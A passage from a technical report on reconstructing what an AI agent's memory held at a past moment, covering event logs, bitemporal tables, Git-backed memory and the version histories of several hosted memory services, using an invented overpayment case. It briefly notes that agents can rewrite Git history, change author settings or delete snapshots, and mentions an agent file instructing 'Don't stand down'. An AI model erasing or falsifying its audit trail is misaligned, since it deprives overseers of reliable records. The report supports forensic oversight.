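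| ChatGPT mobile app | No agent memory on the phone, though it stored conversations | None; the app ran no tools on the phone | No |

The AutoGen result may partly reflect what Walker and colleagues were looking for. Gruber and Hilgert note that Walker's team used traditional disk, memory and network forensics and did not consider reasoning traces or structured records of actions as types of evidence. The system may therefore have stored data even where the table has an empty cell.

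The method should carry over best to agents that keep their memory in files and save their tool calls. Anthropic's agents are plausible candidates. Claude Code keeps notes in text files, and Anthropic's *Persist sessions to external storage* describes a toolkit for building agents that writes session transcripts to the local disk by default. But Claude Code's notes can outlast its transcripts, which leaves no tool calls to replay.

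Any product will have the same blind spot for direct edits. The study's retention periods and file locations are much less likely to apply to other products. They changed even in OpenClaw only months after the version studied.

If an agent saves no usable transcript, the computer's working memory may still contain fragments of its tool calls. Many agents connect to tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, whose messages have a fixed format. Satter, Salmon and colleagues (2026) present MCPRecon, a tool that uses this format to reconstruct exchanges from working memory. Working memory normally loses its contents when the machine is switched off, so an investigator would have to copy it while the machine is running.

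## How a store can record both what was true and what was believed

Overwriting an entry destroys evidence if a memory store keeps only its current text. Developers can avoid this by keeping every change and recording both when each fact was true in the world and when the store listed it as current. Database researchers developed this approach long before AI agents existed, and several designs for agent memory published in 2026 adopt it. It lets an investigator see what a store contained at a past moment, but not what the model read from it.

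### Why the current text cannot identify its history

Suppose the agent in the invented supplier-payment case had never misread the email but had made the same payment anyway. The investigator would find the same text on 9 March.

| Time | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:00 | The agent records a limit of 5,000 | The agent records a limit of 5,000 |
| 5 March, 14:00 | Nothing changes | The agent changes the limit to 50,000 |
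| 6 March, 10:12 | The agent pays 42,000 euros | The agent pays 42,000 euros |
| 7 March, 02:00 | The consolidation job writes 5,000 | The consolidation job writes 5,000 |
| 9 March | The store contains 5,000 | The store contains 5,000 |

In history A the agent paid more than eight times the limit in its memory. In history B it stayed within the limit.

The histories end in the same text because overwriting can produce the same result from different starting values. Setting the limit to 5,000 leaves the same text whether the old limit was 5,000, 50,000 or missing, so nobody can work out the old limit from the new one. Consolidation can lose information in the same way, since a job that merges three notes into one sentence may write exactly what it would have written from two of them.

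Reading the final text does not change the odds between the two histories, because both were certain to produce it. An investigator who thought history A nine times as likely as history B before reading it should still think so afterwards. If the job rewrites the entry in both histories, the file's "last modified" timestamp is the same too. Only evidence from outside the current text, such as a transcript or a saved version, can change the odds.

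*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) observes that agent memory systems often keep no accessible copy of what they overwrite or merge. It proposes logging every write and saving copies of the whole memory.

### Event logs

An event log makes it possible to define the state of a store at any past time. Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on be the changes in the order in which the store recorded them, and let S₀ be the store before the first change. The state at time t is then

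S(t) = apply(eₙ, … apply(e₂, apply(e₁, S₀)) …)

where eₙ is the last change recorded at or before t. For the payment at 10:12 on 6 March, n is 2, because the consolidation job made the third change later.

Software engineers call this design event sourcing. In *ESAA* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, the log holds the permanent record and the current state is only a "projection" of it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) points out that an ordinary query over the log can then answer questions such as what an agent believed before it changed a rule.

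Timestamps alone may not provide the fixed order that the definition requires, because two changes can have the same timestamp. Su and colleagues therefore give each change a sequence number as well as a time. *L3M* (2026), a design for an agent's supporting software, also numbers its records and allows only one process to add them, so two writers cannot assign the same number.

The log must also be complete. A finance manager who edits a memory file in a text editor bypasses both the log and the session transcripts. *ESAA* reduces this risk by preventing the agent from writing to the state directly. The agent proposes a change, and a separate program checks, logs and applies it. This works only if people and scheduled jobs must also submit their changes to that program.

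Each log entry needs to contain the result of a change, not just the instruction that led to it. If an entry contains only "consolidate the notes on this supplier", replaying it means asking a model to consolidate them again, and the model may write something different. Storing the text that the job produced makes it possible to replay the change without a model.

An entry can also include a link to the activity that caused it. *Springdrift* (2026), another design for persistent agents, logs model calls and tool runs separately from memory and lets investigators trace each fact to the cycle of activity that created it. An investigator could then trace the change to 50,000 directly to the session in which the agent misread the email.

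### Snapshots and the cost of storage

Replaying a long log from the beginning takes time, so a store can save snapshots as starting points. To find the state at time t, software loads the last snapshot taken at or before t and applies only the changes recorded after it, up to t.

A snapshot adds no information to a complete log, but it can show that a log is incomplete. Starting from Monday's snapshot and replaying the day's logged changes should produce Tuesday's snapshot. If it doesn't, something probably changed the memory without logging it, or one of the records is damaged.

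The main trade-off is between storage and the length of the replay. Take a store that stays at about 200 KB and receives 300 writes a day of 1 KB each, or 109,500 writes a year:

| What the store keeps | Calculation | Storage after a year | Most changes to replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full snapshot after every write | 109,500 × 200 KB | 21.9 GB | 0 |
| Changes only | 109,500 × 1 KB | 0.11 GB | 109,500 |
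| Changes and a daily snapshot | 109,500 × 1 KB + 365 × 200 KB | 0.18 GB | 300 |

Adding daily snapshots to the log takes only 0.07 GB and shortens the longest replay from a year's changes to a day's. Saving a full snapshot after every write takes 120 times as much space as the log and daily snapshots together.

Su and colleagues still chose full snapshots so that they could restore old versions quickly. That is reasonable for one agent with a small store, since 21.9 GB is cheap. A company with a thousand such agents would need 21.9 TB instead of 0.18 TB. Compression would narrow the gap, because successive snapshots are almost identical.

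### Valid time and transaction time

An event log with one timestamp per change shows what the store held, but Banu (2026) notes in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* that with a single time, a change in the world looks the same as a correction to the record. The limit in the store went from 50,000 to 5,000 euros on 7 March. If the supplier's real limit fell that day, the payment of 42,000 on 6 March was correct, but if the job was correcting an error, the agent had paid 37,000 too much.

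Temporal databases give each fact a valid time, when it is true in the world, and a transaction time, when the store holds it. The database researchers Richard Snodgrass and Christian Jensen did much of the founding work on this model. Banu credits Snodgrass with showing that the two times are independent. A store may record a fact before it becomes true, such as a limit that takes effect next month, or correct it after it has stopped being true.

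The international standard for SQL, the main language for querying databases, first covered both times in its SQL:2011 edition, which calls them application time and system time. A first attempt to add them began in 1995 and ended without success in 2001, and a second began in 2008. *Temporal Databases* (2019), a PGCon conference talk, explains the two times as the "history of the thing" and the "history of the database", and lists three more pairs of names from other authors.

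Papers on agent memory use their own names for transaction time. *LEDGER* (2026) calls it "recording time", *Time and Space* (2026) calls it "ingestion time", and Rajah's *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes an engine that answers questions from a collection of documents, calls it "belief time". In an example from *Time and Space*, whether a personal assistant knew about a trip before paying for it is a question about ingestion time, while whether the trip was still planned on 27 January is a question about valid time.

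### The payment as three rows

A store with both times would hold the history of the supplier's limit as three rows:

| Row | Limit | True from | True until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 March | Open | 3 March, 09:00 | 5 March, 14:00 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 1 March | Open | 5 March, 14:00 | 7 March, 02:00 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 1 March | Open | 7 March, 02:00 | Open |

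"Open" means the period has not ended, which a database can represent with a date in the far future. The table assumes the agent took the email to mean that the limit had been 50,000 since 1 March. If the agent had thought the limit rose on 5 March, the store would need a fourth row to record that the limit was 5,000 until then.

The "true" columns hold claims that may be false. Row 2 was false from the start, but the store must keep it because it was the recorded belief when the agent paid.

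An investigator can put both main questions to the store with the same SQL query by filling in two times:

```sql
SELECT amount
FROM payment_limits
WHERE supplier = 'Supplier A'
  AND true_from <= :true_at
  AND :true_at < true_until
  AND recorded_from <= :recorded_at
  AND :recorded_at < recorded_until;
```

| Question | true_at | recorded_at | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the limit on 6 March, as known now? | 6 March, 10:12 | 9 March, 09:00 | 5,000 (row 3) |
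| What limit did the memory hold when the agent paid? | 6 March, 10:12 | 6 March, 10:12 | 50,000 (row 2) |
| What was the limit on 2 March, as known now? | 2 March, 12:00 | 9 March, 09:00 | 5,000 (row 3) |
| What limit did the memory hold on 2 March? | 2 March, 12:00 | 2 March, 12:00 | None |

The first two answers show that the payment was over the real limit but within the recorded one. The last two differ because the limit already applied on 2 March but the agent did not record it until the next day.

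The words "as known now" mean that the answer to the first question depends on when the investigator asks it. On the afternoon of 6 March, the answer would have been 50,000, because the error had not yet been corrected. The query returns the store's current record of 6 March, which is only as reliable as the latest correction.

### Exact boundaries

Row 1 ends at 14:00 on 5 March, and row 2 begins at the same moment. Temporal databases normally use half-open intervals, written [start, end), which include their start but not their end, so only row 2 applies at exactly 14:00. The query above follows this convention by using "<=" for the start and "<" for the end.

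If both rows included 14:00, the query would return two limits for that moment. Ending row 1 one second earlier would leave a gap, so a query for half a second before 14:00 would return nothing. With half-open intervals, adjacent records "snap together", in the PostgreSQL wiki's words, without any special rule for the boundary.

### Backdated corrections

Sometimes people discover only later what was true. Suppose that at 09:00 on 12 March the finance department finds a signed amendment that raised the limit to 45,000, effective 6 March. The store closes row 3 at that time and adds two rows, both recorded from 12 March. One gives the limit as 5,000 from 1 March until 6 March, and the other gives it as 45,000 from 6 March onwards.

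The answer to the first question, what the limit was on 6 March as known now, changes to 45,000, so the payment was within the real limit after all. The answer to the second does not change, because the memory still held 50,000 when the agent paid. The investigator can also look up what the store held on 9 March and find 5,000, which explains why a report written that day called the payment excessive.

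The valid time of the new rows can legitimately start before anyone recorded them, but backdating their transaction time would make the store appear to have held information that it did not yet have. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a store in which the program that saves a memory supplies its valid time, while the database sets the transaction time. An update or deletion closes the old version but leaves it in the database.

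Some designs, such as the one in *LEDGER*, require the two times to be the same, so a fact counts as true from the moment the store records it. Such a store would date the original limit from 3 March instead of 1 March, and it could not represent the amendment's start on 6 March.

### Clock errors

The transaction time is only as accurate as the clock that sets it. Small clock errors matter when a change and an action are close together. They are harmless in the supplier case, because the nearest changes came about 20 hours before the payment and 16 hours after it.

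Suppose the agent changed the limit to 50,000 at 10:11 on 6 March by the database's clock, and the payment system's clock was two minutes ahead. A payment stamped 10:12 would have happened at 10:10 by the database's clock, when the memory still held 5,000. An as-of query for 10:12 would return 50,000, leading an investigator to wrongly clear the agent.

Sequence numbers solve this problem inside the store but don't help place an event from another machine. If the agent's software saved the version number of the memory it read before each payment, the investigator would not need to compare the clocks.

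A clock that moves backwards can make a value disappear from the history. If a store uses local time, an entry written at 02:50 on the night the clocks go back may appear to end at 02:10, although it lasted 20 minutes. No time is both after 02:50 and before 02:10, so an as-of query will never return that entry. Rajah uses universal time (UTC), which has no seasonal change. Rajah also uses the database's clock when a program queries for changes since its last check, so errors in the program's own clock don't cause it to miss changes or count them twice.

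### TOKI and contradictory memories

When a new claim contradicts a stored one, software has to choose which to treat as current. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) describes four strategies already in use and defines each as an operation on a store that records both times. In its example, the memory records that a patient called Alice takes penicillin, and a later write records that she takes amoxicillin.

| Strategy | How it picks the winner | Alice's medication | The supplier's limit |
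|---|---|---|---|
| Last-writer-wins | The latest write wins | Amoxicillin | 50,000 |
| Evidence-weighted | The claim with the higher confidence score wins | Depends on the scores | 5,000, if the contract scores higher than the email |
| Await-confirmation | The store waits for an outside decision | A clinician decides | The finance manager decides |
| Per-rule policy | A stored rule decides | The rule reflects a list of approved drugs | 5,000, if the rule accepts limits only from contracts |

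The choice of strategy might have prevented the bad payment, but all the strategies keep a record that an investigator can use. Each saves the winning claim as the current row and puts the losing one in an "audit row", along with the sources of both claims and the strategy used to choose between them. Ordinary searches ignore audit rows, so the agent does not see the rejected value. Without audit rows, the overwritten fact becomes unrecoverable, which Wang calls "audit erasure".

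Wang also specifies how strictly the database must isolate concurrent writes. If isolation is weak under last-writer-wins, the agent and the finance manager could both read a limit of 5,000 and each save a new one. Whoever saved second would overwrite the first change without having seen it.

Another problem is that a language model judging between two claims may pick a different one when given the same pair again. Wang calls this "replay inconsistency". If the model picks the first claim with probability p each time, two independent judgements disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For example, if p is 0.9, they disagree 18 per cent of the time.

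TOKI deals with this by saving the judge's verdict before it saves the change. It files the verdict under the claims the judge compared and the exact settings, including the prompt and the model version. A replay looks up the saved verdict instead of asking the model again. Wang proves that some such record is necessary, because for any system that keeps none and whose judge can vary, there is a possible history that a replay would resolve differently.

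The proof matters most for systems that rebuild their memory from the original claims. If a store has saved the winning rows with their times, an investigator can read the old state directly, and the verdict mainly helps explain how the false limit won.

In Wang's analysis of eight systems, every existing system that used a model as judge was vulnerable to audit erasure, replay inconsistency or a third failure involving simultaneous changes to confidence scores. This assessment comes from TOKI's own designer, and it identifies possible failures without measuring how often they occur. Wang considered the comparison too small to claim that TOKI performs better overall than other memory systems.

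The scheme also depends on detecting the contradiction. TOKI treats two facts as contradictory if they concern the same property of the same subject, give different values and overlap in valid time. If a model stored the contract's figure as "payment limit" and the email's as "maximum transfer", TOKI would treat them as compatible and keep both as current. Its operations work on individual facts, so they don't cover a consolidation job that rewrites a page of free text.

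### Belief time in post-graph-rag

Rajah's engine uses a language model to extract relations, such as which company owns another, from documents and stores them in a PostgreSQL database. Each relation can have a period of validity, which the engine fills in only if the text states one. Each relation also has two timestamps for belief time, which record when it entered the store and when the store stopped treating it as current.

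Few documents give exact dates, so the engine resolves many conflicts by document order. An operator lists pairs of relations that cannot both be true at the same time, such as "friend of" and "enemy of". If a later document states a relation that conflicts with one from an earlier document, the engine ends the older relation's belief time but keeps the relation in the store.

Rajah describes the question that belief time answers as "what would this system have told you in March". The engine can select the relations it held as current at that time, but an answer also depends on other things that it does not preserve in the same way:

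- When a document changes, the engine removes the old passages from its working data and extracts the document again. The database library underneath keeps history tables, which may still contain them, but the belief-time filter works only on relations.
- Summaries of groups of related entities help answer broad questions. The engine deletes and rebuilds them, so the current ones may reflect documents that it had not yet seen in March.
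- If a relation has no creation time because it predates that feature, the engine treats it as always known. A query about March could therefore return something that the engine learned in April.

The filter gives an investigator the relations behind a past answer, but it does not reproduce the answer. Even when given all the old text, the language model may word the answer differently or reach another conclusion.

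### Whether a past belief is exactly reconstructible

Banu claims that what an agent believed at the time of a past decision "is exactly reconstructible from the append-only history". If "believed" means what the store held as current, the claim is right under certain conditions, because the store never changes a row's recorded period after closing the row. If it closes an open row today, the period ends today, which is later than any past moment the investigator could ask about. So no later change can affect which rows were current at 10:12 on 6 March.

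This argument assumes that every change goes through the store, that nobody alters old rows and that the clock never runs backwards. Banu's own software departs slightly from the second assumption, because it closes a record by writing the end time into it. This does little harm when a fact is corrected, since the replacement has its own start time and points back to the record it replaced. But when the software withdraws a fact without replacing it, the change to the old record appears to be the only trace, whereas a full event log would have a separate entry for the withdrawal.

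If "believed" means what the agent itself knew, the claim does not follow, even by Banu's definition of knowledge. By that definition, an agent knows something only if it is true in every situation that would look the same to that agent. If two stores differ only in the supplier's limit, and an agent pays an invoice without looking at either store, both situations look the same to the agent, so it does not know the limit in either. The reconstruction would still give its belief as 50,000.

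This gap can exist even if the agent searches its memory. When *Springdrift* starts, by default it loads only the last 30 days of facts into the tables its memory tools normally search. In March, replaying the permanent files could return a limit the agent recorded in January, but the agent's own search might miss it.

Banu's software could narrow this gap. Before each stage of a task, it packages the facts for that stage with the query and the time of the read. If an operator kept these packages, an investigator could check whether the agent received the limit before it paid. *L3M* goes further and builds the model's entire input from the log by a fixed procedure. An investigator who still had the version of the program that ran that day could then replay the log up to the payment to recover both the model's input and the state of the memory.

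Neither design records what the model relied on.

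## Versioning memory files and managed memory stores

Operators can keep past versions of an agent's memory without building a temporal database. Git, the version-control program that most software developers use, can do this for a folder of files, and some hosted memory stores keep old versions automatically. Git saves the state of the whole folder at each commit, while Anthropic's and Google's services save versions of each memory separately, so an investigator has to piece them together to see the whole store at a past moment. Most public information about these services comes from their makers, whose documentation describes what a history should contain but reports no tests of whether it is complete.

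### A memory folder under Git

Git saves each version of the memory store as a snapshot called a commit. A commit records every file in the folder at one moment, along with an author, a date, a short message and the identifier of the previous commit. Git stores an unchanged file only once, so frequent commits to a folder of short notes take up little space.

An investigator gets the most from this if the agent's software makes one commit for every write, uses a name that belongs only to the agent, and puts the session's identifier in the message. Suppose the agent in the invented supplier case keeps the payment limit in a file called supplier-a.md. Two commands retrieve the limit at the time of the payment:

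```bash
git rev-list -1 --first-parent --before="2026-03-06T10:12:00+01:00" main
git show <commit>:supplier-a.md
```

The first command prints the identifier of the last commit on the main branch at or before 10:12 on 6 March. The second takes that identifier in place of `<commit>` and prints the file as it stood then, with a limit of 50,000. `git log -p -- supplier-a.md` shows every change to the file with its author and date. `git worktree add ../at-payment <commit>` puts a copy of the whole folder, as it stood at the time of the payment, next to the current one.

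### How a Git history can mislead

Git stores only what someone commits, so daily commits can miss a short-lived change just as nightly copies can. A late commit also records the wrong time for a change. Suppose the agent raises its recorded payment limit from 5,000 to 50,000 at 10:11, pays at 10:12 and commits at 10:20. A query for the limit at 10:12 then returns 5,000, and the agent appears to have ignored it. Uncommitted changes exist only in the working folder, so an investigator should copy the entire folder before running any command that could discard them.

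Git takes a commit's dates from the machine that makes the commit. It records an author date, when someone first wrote the change, and a committer date, when someone created the current commit. The `--before` option uses the committer date. A wrong clock makes both dates wrong, and any program on the machine can set them to other values through two environment variables. If a hosting service logged when it received the commit, that time is better evidence because the agent's machine did not set it.

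People and agents with write access can also rewrite the history by replacing old commits and forcing the hosted copy to accept the new ones. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and the previous commit's identifier, so changing the 5 March commit also changes the identifiers of all later commits. Someone who had recorded a later identifier elsewhere would notice the change, but an investigator with only the rewritten copy might not. The machine where the history was rewritten usually keeps the replaced commits for a few weeks.

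Git takes a commit's author name from the settings on the machine. If the agent and its operator share an account, Git may record the same name for both. Such a history of MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md would have shown when the line "Don't stand down" was added, but not whether the agent or the operator added it. Separate names prevent accidental confusion, but an agent with command-line access can change the setting. A signed commit is stronger evidence of who made it because the signature requires a secret key, as long as the agent cannot use the operator's key.

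### Letta's Git-backed memory

Letta, a company that makes software for persistent agents, keeps each agent's memory in a Git repository, meaning a folder with its history. According to Letta's *MemFS*, the company hosts the repository for cloud agents, and every computer the agent runs on gets a working copy. The agent edits this copy with ordinary file tools, and the edits stay on that computer until someone commits them and pushes them to the hosted repository. Operators who run an agent only locally have to make their own backups.

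Letta announced the design in *Context Repositories*, writing that Git versions every change "automatically". But according to an earlier edition of Letta's *MemFS*, the agent had to commit its own changes with plain Git commands, and the software reminded it periodically if it had not. If an agent had edited the limit twice between commits, the history would have contained only the second figure.

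Letta loads files at the top level of the folder into the system prompt on every turn (older agents use a subfolder named system), and the agent opens other files when it needs them. Each commit preserves the folder's layout, so an investigator can see which files Letta should have loaded at the time of an incident. If an agent moved supplier-a.md into a subfolder, the limit could drop out of the context window without any change to its text, and Git would record the move.

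Letta's background jobs complicate searches by date. A job that reviews recent conversations works in a separate copy of the memory and merges its changes when it finishes. For example, a job might commit a new limit at 01:30 and merge it at 02:00. At 01:45, the main agent still had the old limit, but a plain search by date would return the commit from 01:30. The `--first-parent` option avoids this by following only the main line of commits, but it works only if the merge created its own commit. If Git instead moved the main branch forward to the job's last commit, the commit history doesn't record the time of the merge, and the investigator needs Git's reflog, a local log of when each branch moved.

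Another job, which Letta calls defragmentation, backs up the memory and then reorganises it into 15 to 25 files. Afterwards, the payment limit may be in a file with a different name, and the history of supplier-a.md ends. The investigator can search for the figure with `git log -S "50,000"`, which lists the commits that added or removed that text.

### Memoria

MatrixOrigin's *Memoria* offers similar operations for memories in a database. Users and agents can name a snapshot of the store, try out changes on a separate branch, preview a merge and roll back. MatrixOrigin advertises it as Git for agent memory, but it runs on the MatrixOne database, which uses copy-on-write. A new snapshot therefore shares the existing data and takes up new space only for what changes later.

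MatrixOrigin claims that every change has a snapshot and a chain of provenance. It also claims an advantage over Letta and other systems, whose version control it describes as "File-level or none". This description does not match Letta's current design, in which one commit covers the whole folder.

For an investigator, the main worry is that the agent can delete the evidence. One of its tools deletes snapshots by name, prefix or age, and the instructions that MatrixOrigin supplies for agents cover "snapshot cleanup". An agent could delete the snapshot from the day of an incident during cleanup, without meaning to hide anything. The tool list has a command for rolling back to a snapshot but none for reading one, so someone with only these tools would need to save the current memory before rolling back.

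### Anthropic's memory stores

In Anthropic's hosted stores, each memory is a text document with a path, such as /limit.md, and has its own versions. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists three kinds of change: created, modified and deleted. Only redaction, which removes the content of an old version, can alter a version. Versions belong to the store and remain after the memory is deleted, but Anthropic guarantees to keep them for only 30 days.

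An update that leaves a memory unchanged adds no version. If the consolidation job in the supplier case had found a limit of 5,000 and written 5,000 again, the version history would contain no record of that write.

Each version can record who wrote it: an agent's session, a person, an API key (a credential that a program uses) or a service account (a login for a program). Anthropic's announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, says developers can tell which agent and session a memory came from. However, according to Anthropic's reference page for listing versions, *메모리 버전 목록 조회*, the record identifies the session that made the change but not the person or key that started that session, so it "names who made the write, not who is ultimately responsible". To learn why the limit became 50,000, the investigator would have to open that session's transcript and find the misread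 email.

The same page describes a filter that returns everything one session wrote to a store. After finding the session that misread the email, the investigator could use this filter to check whether that session had corrupted any other memories.

Anthropic provides no restore command. To roll back a memory, the operator retrieves the old version and writes its text back. This adds a new version, so the history includes the rollback.

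Anthropic's consolidation jobs, called Dreams, break this continuity because each job writes its results to a new store and leaves the earlier history in the old one. Anthropic suggests switching agents to the new store and then archiving or deleting the original. Archiving makes the original read-only, but deleting it also deletes every version in it, so an operator who may need to investigate later should archive it.

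### Google's Memory Bank

Memory Bank, part of Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform, extracts facts from conversations and consolidates them with the facts it already stores. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* explains that Memory Bank saves a version, called a revision, when a memory changes. If Memory Bank generated the change from a conversation, the revision contains both the information it extracted and the memory's text after consolidation.

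Comparing the extracted fact with the consolidated memory can show where an error arose. Suppose the supplier's email only asked for a higher limit. If the extracted fact is "Supplier A asked for a limit of 50,000 euros" and the consolidated memory gives 50,000 as the actual limit, the mistake happened in consolidation. If the extracted fact already gives 50,000 as the limit, the mistake happened earlier, when the service read the conversation. Anthropic's versions contain only the resulting text, so an investigator has to look for the intermediate steps in the transcript.

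Google's documented revision format includes a creation time but no author. A program that asks the service to generate memories can attach labels, such as the identifier of the data source, and an investigator can later filter by them. Attribution therefore depends on whether the operator added labels beforehand.

Revisions are on by default, but a program can turn them off for the whole service instance or for a single request. If a request made the change to 50,000 with revisions off, and a later request restored 5,000 with revisions on, the revisions before and after the change would both show 5,000. Until that later request, comparing the live memory with its newest revision would have exposed the missing change.

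Memory Bank has a command for rolling back a memory. When a memory is deleted, Memory Bank adds a revision with empty text, and the memory's revisions remain readable for up to 48 hours.

### Cloudflare's Agent Memory

Cloudflare keeps superseded facts and instructions, while events, such as a deployment or a decision, accumulate. The service also stores the original messages word for word, so an investigator could find both the superseded limit of 50,000 and the conversation that led to it.

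The service relies on the topic label it assigns to each memory to link an old fact to the new one. If it gave the two limits different labels, it would miss the contradiction, as TOKI can, and searches could return both.

Cloudflare computes a message's identifier from its content and session so that sending the same conversation twice does not create duplicates. Two separate messages in one session that both say "Approved" would therefore seem to get the same identifier, and an investigator might find only one approval where a manager gave two.

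Cloudflare's *Agents that remember* (2026) announced the service as a private beta in April and describes memory profiles that several agents and people can share. A program can supply a session identifier when it saves a memory, but neither of Cloudflare's descriptions of the service mentions a field for the memory's author or a way to read stored memory as it was at a past time. Cloudflare promises that users can export every memory, so an operator could keep dated exports as snapshots.

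### How the systems compare

| System | Unit versioned | Author recorded | Past-time read | Whole-store snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | The whole folder, at each commit | Name in the Git settings | Yes, with Git commands | Yes, every commit |
| Memoria | The whole store, at each snapshot | Its maker claims provenance for every change | By rolling back to a snapshot | Yes |
| Anthropic memory stores | One memory | Session, person, API key or service account | Yes, for one memory at a time | No; the investigator must rebuild it |
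| Google Memory Bank | One memory | No, unless the operator adds labels | Yes, for one memory at a time | No; the investigator must rebuild it |
| Cloudflare Agent Memory | One fact or instruction | None described; a program can supply a session identifier | None described | None described; the operator can export memories |

The table summarises documentation, and a product may behave differently in practice. Anthropic's announcement includes customer results, such as 97 per cent fewer first-pass errors at the Japanese company Rakuten, but these measure the agents' performance and do not cover the version history.

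Operators can test a store's version history before relying on it. They could perform a known series of operations on a trial store, including two changes within a second, a rename, a deletion and an update that leaves the value the same. They could then check which of these the service returns, in what order and under whose name.

### Rebuilding a store from the versions of its memories

Anthropic advertises "point-in-time recovery", but its version commands return individual memories. To see the store as it stood at a past time t, an investigator has to combine them. For each memory m, let v(m, t) be the last version written at or before t. The store at that time was

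S(t) = { the path and content of v(m, t), for every m where v(m, t) exists and is not a deletion }

Suppose the agent in the supplier case used a store with four memories. The complete list of versions, oldest first, is:

| Written | Memory | Change | Path | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 17:00 | A | Created | /approver.md | Weber |
| 3 March, 09:00 | B | Created | /limit.md | 5,000 |
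| 3 March, 09:05 | C | Created | /notes.md | Pay in euros |
| 4 March, 09:00 | D | Created | /hold.md | Make no payments until the audit ends |
| 4 March, 11:30 | A | Modified | /approver.md | Ortiz |
| 5 March, 14:00 | B | Modified | /limit.md | 50,000 |
| 5 March, 16:00 | C | Modified | /currency.md | Pay in euros |
| 6 March, 09:30 | D | Deleted | /hold.md | None |
| 7 March, 02:00 | B | Modified | /limit.md | 5,000 |

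The investigator wants the store as it stood at 10:12 on 6 March, when the agent paid. The last row is too late, so it drops out. Of the remaining eight, the investigator keeps the newest for each memory:

| Memory | Last version at or before 10:12 | In the rebuilt store |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 March, 11:30 | /approver.md: Ortiz |
| B | 5 March, 14:00 | /limit.md: 50,000 |
| C | 5 March, 16:00 | /currency.md: Pay in euros |
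| D | 6 March, 09:30, a deletion | Nothing |

The deletion of memory D matters most here, because a program that skipped versions without content would use the previous version of D and put the payment hold in the rebuilt store. The investigator would then accuse the agent of paying during a hold that was no longer in its memory. The deletion is also worth investigating because someone or something removed the hold 42 minutes before the payment. The version's author field is a place to start.

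The program has to group by each memory's permanent identifier, because a memory's path can change. If it grouped by path, memory C would appear twice, once as /notes.md and once as /currency.md.

Anthropic's listing makes the procedure fairly simple, because it can return all versions in a store up to a given time, newest first. In outline, a program could do this:

```python
latest = {}
for v in versions_up_to(t):              # newest first
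    latest.setdefault(v.memory_id, v)    # keep the first one seen

store = {v.path: v.content
         for v in latest.values()
         if v.operation != "deleted"}
```

Each request returns at most 20 versions when the full text is included, and a store can hold 10,000 memories, so rebuilding a full store could take 500 requests or more. A program that stopped after the first request would silently miss almost everything. Any program that rebuilds a store also has to flag redacted versions, whose path and content are blank.

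Expired versions are harder to notice because the memory may be absent from the result. In Anthropic's stores, the first version of any memory is labeled "created". If the oldest surviving version is labeled "modified", at least one earlier version is missing, and the investigator should treat the memory's content before that point as unknown.

Google's documented listing covers one memory at a time, so the investigator first needs the names of all memories that existed at t, including deleted ones that the current store no longer lists. An operator can record these names in advance by logging the service's responses, which name each memory it creates, changes or deletes.

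A rebuilt store can show a job half finished. If a consolidation job updates the approver at 02:00:01 and the limit at 02:00:03, the store at 02:00:02 contains the new approver and the old limit. This is correct, because an agent reading the store at that moment could have seen that combination. With Git, the job might put both changes in one commit, and an as-of query would then return both or neither, even though the files in the working folder changed one after the other.

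### Why a session may have read an older copy

An agent sometimes works with a copy of the memory store. Anthropic lets companies run an agent's tools on their own machines. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, a program on the company's machine downloads the session's memory stores when it takes on the session. The program keeps the copy in sync with the store, but a change in one takes time to reach the other.

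Suppose the finance manager had corrected the limit to 5,000 through Anthropic's website at 10:11 on 6 March, one minute before the payment. The store rebuilt for 10:12 would contain 5,000, but the agent's copy might still have contained 50,000. The agent could also have acted on a change it had just made to its own copy, before that change reached the store.

Even an agent with direct access to a memory file can use old text. If it opened the file at 09:50 and kept the text in its context window, a correction at 10:11 would have had no effect unless the agent opened the file again.

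Letta's design has the same gap between computers, because an edit on one does not reach the others until the agent commits and pushes it. For repositories shared by several agents, Tessl's *managing shared memory*, a copy of Letta's instructions to agents, explains that the software pushes committed changes after each turn. Other agents therefore cannot see a change during the turn that produced it. The database company Neo4j similarly warns in *Cross-agent memory sharing* that agents using a shared store may cache results or read before the system has finished processing new information.

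The session record can show which text the agent received. With self-hosted machines, tool results still go to Anthropic, so the text may survive there after the company deletes its local copy. Anthropic also saves a hash of each version's content. If the agent's tool returned the complete file unaltered, the investigator can hash that text and look for the matching version. A match with the version from 5 March would show that the agent read 50,000, regardless of what the store contained at 10:12. Two versions with identical text would share a hash, but the investigator would still know what the agent had read.

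### Agents with several stores

An agent may use more than one store. Anthropic allows up to eight per session, and Letta's *Shared memory* describes repositories that belong to an organisation, in addition to each agent's own. To reconstruct what the agent could read at a given moment, an investigator has to rebuild every store as it was then.

Suppose the supplier's limit is in one store and company policy is in another. At 11:00 on 6 March, someone adds a rule to the policy store that payments over 10,000 euros need a second approval. An investigator who combines the limit from 10:12 with a copy of the policy from that evening gets a memory that did not exist at the time of the payment. The agent would seem to have broken a rule that came into force 48 minutes after it paid.

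Version numbers and Git commit identifiers are specific to each store, so they can't be used to match versions across stores. Instead, the investigator has to choose one reference time, put all timestamps in the same time zone, and find the version of each store that was current at that time. Because the stores' clocks may differ, the investigator should consider the state both before and after any change made close to the time of the payment.

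Here too, software could avoid most of this work by saving with each payment which versions the agent was using. In Anthropic's sessions, the operator attaches the stores when creating a session and cannot add or remove any while it is running, so the investigator at least knows which ones to rebuild.

### A proposed common format

*Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) proposes common rules for storing agent memory. Infantado and Leroux published it in July 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. They state that it is not an IETF standard, and it expires on 20 January 2027.

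The draft objects to silent overwriting because it hides what changed, who changed it and whether a later action depended on the old version. Under the proposed rules, every change creates an immutable version and an event log entry, and the change fails if the service cannot save both. The service assigns timestamps and a sequence number, and clock time alone never determines the order. Google's option to make a change without saving a revision would break these rules.

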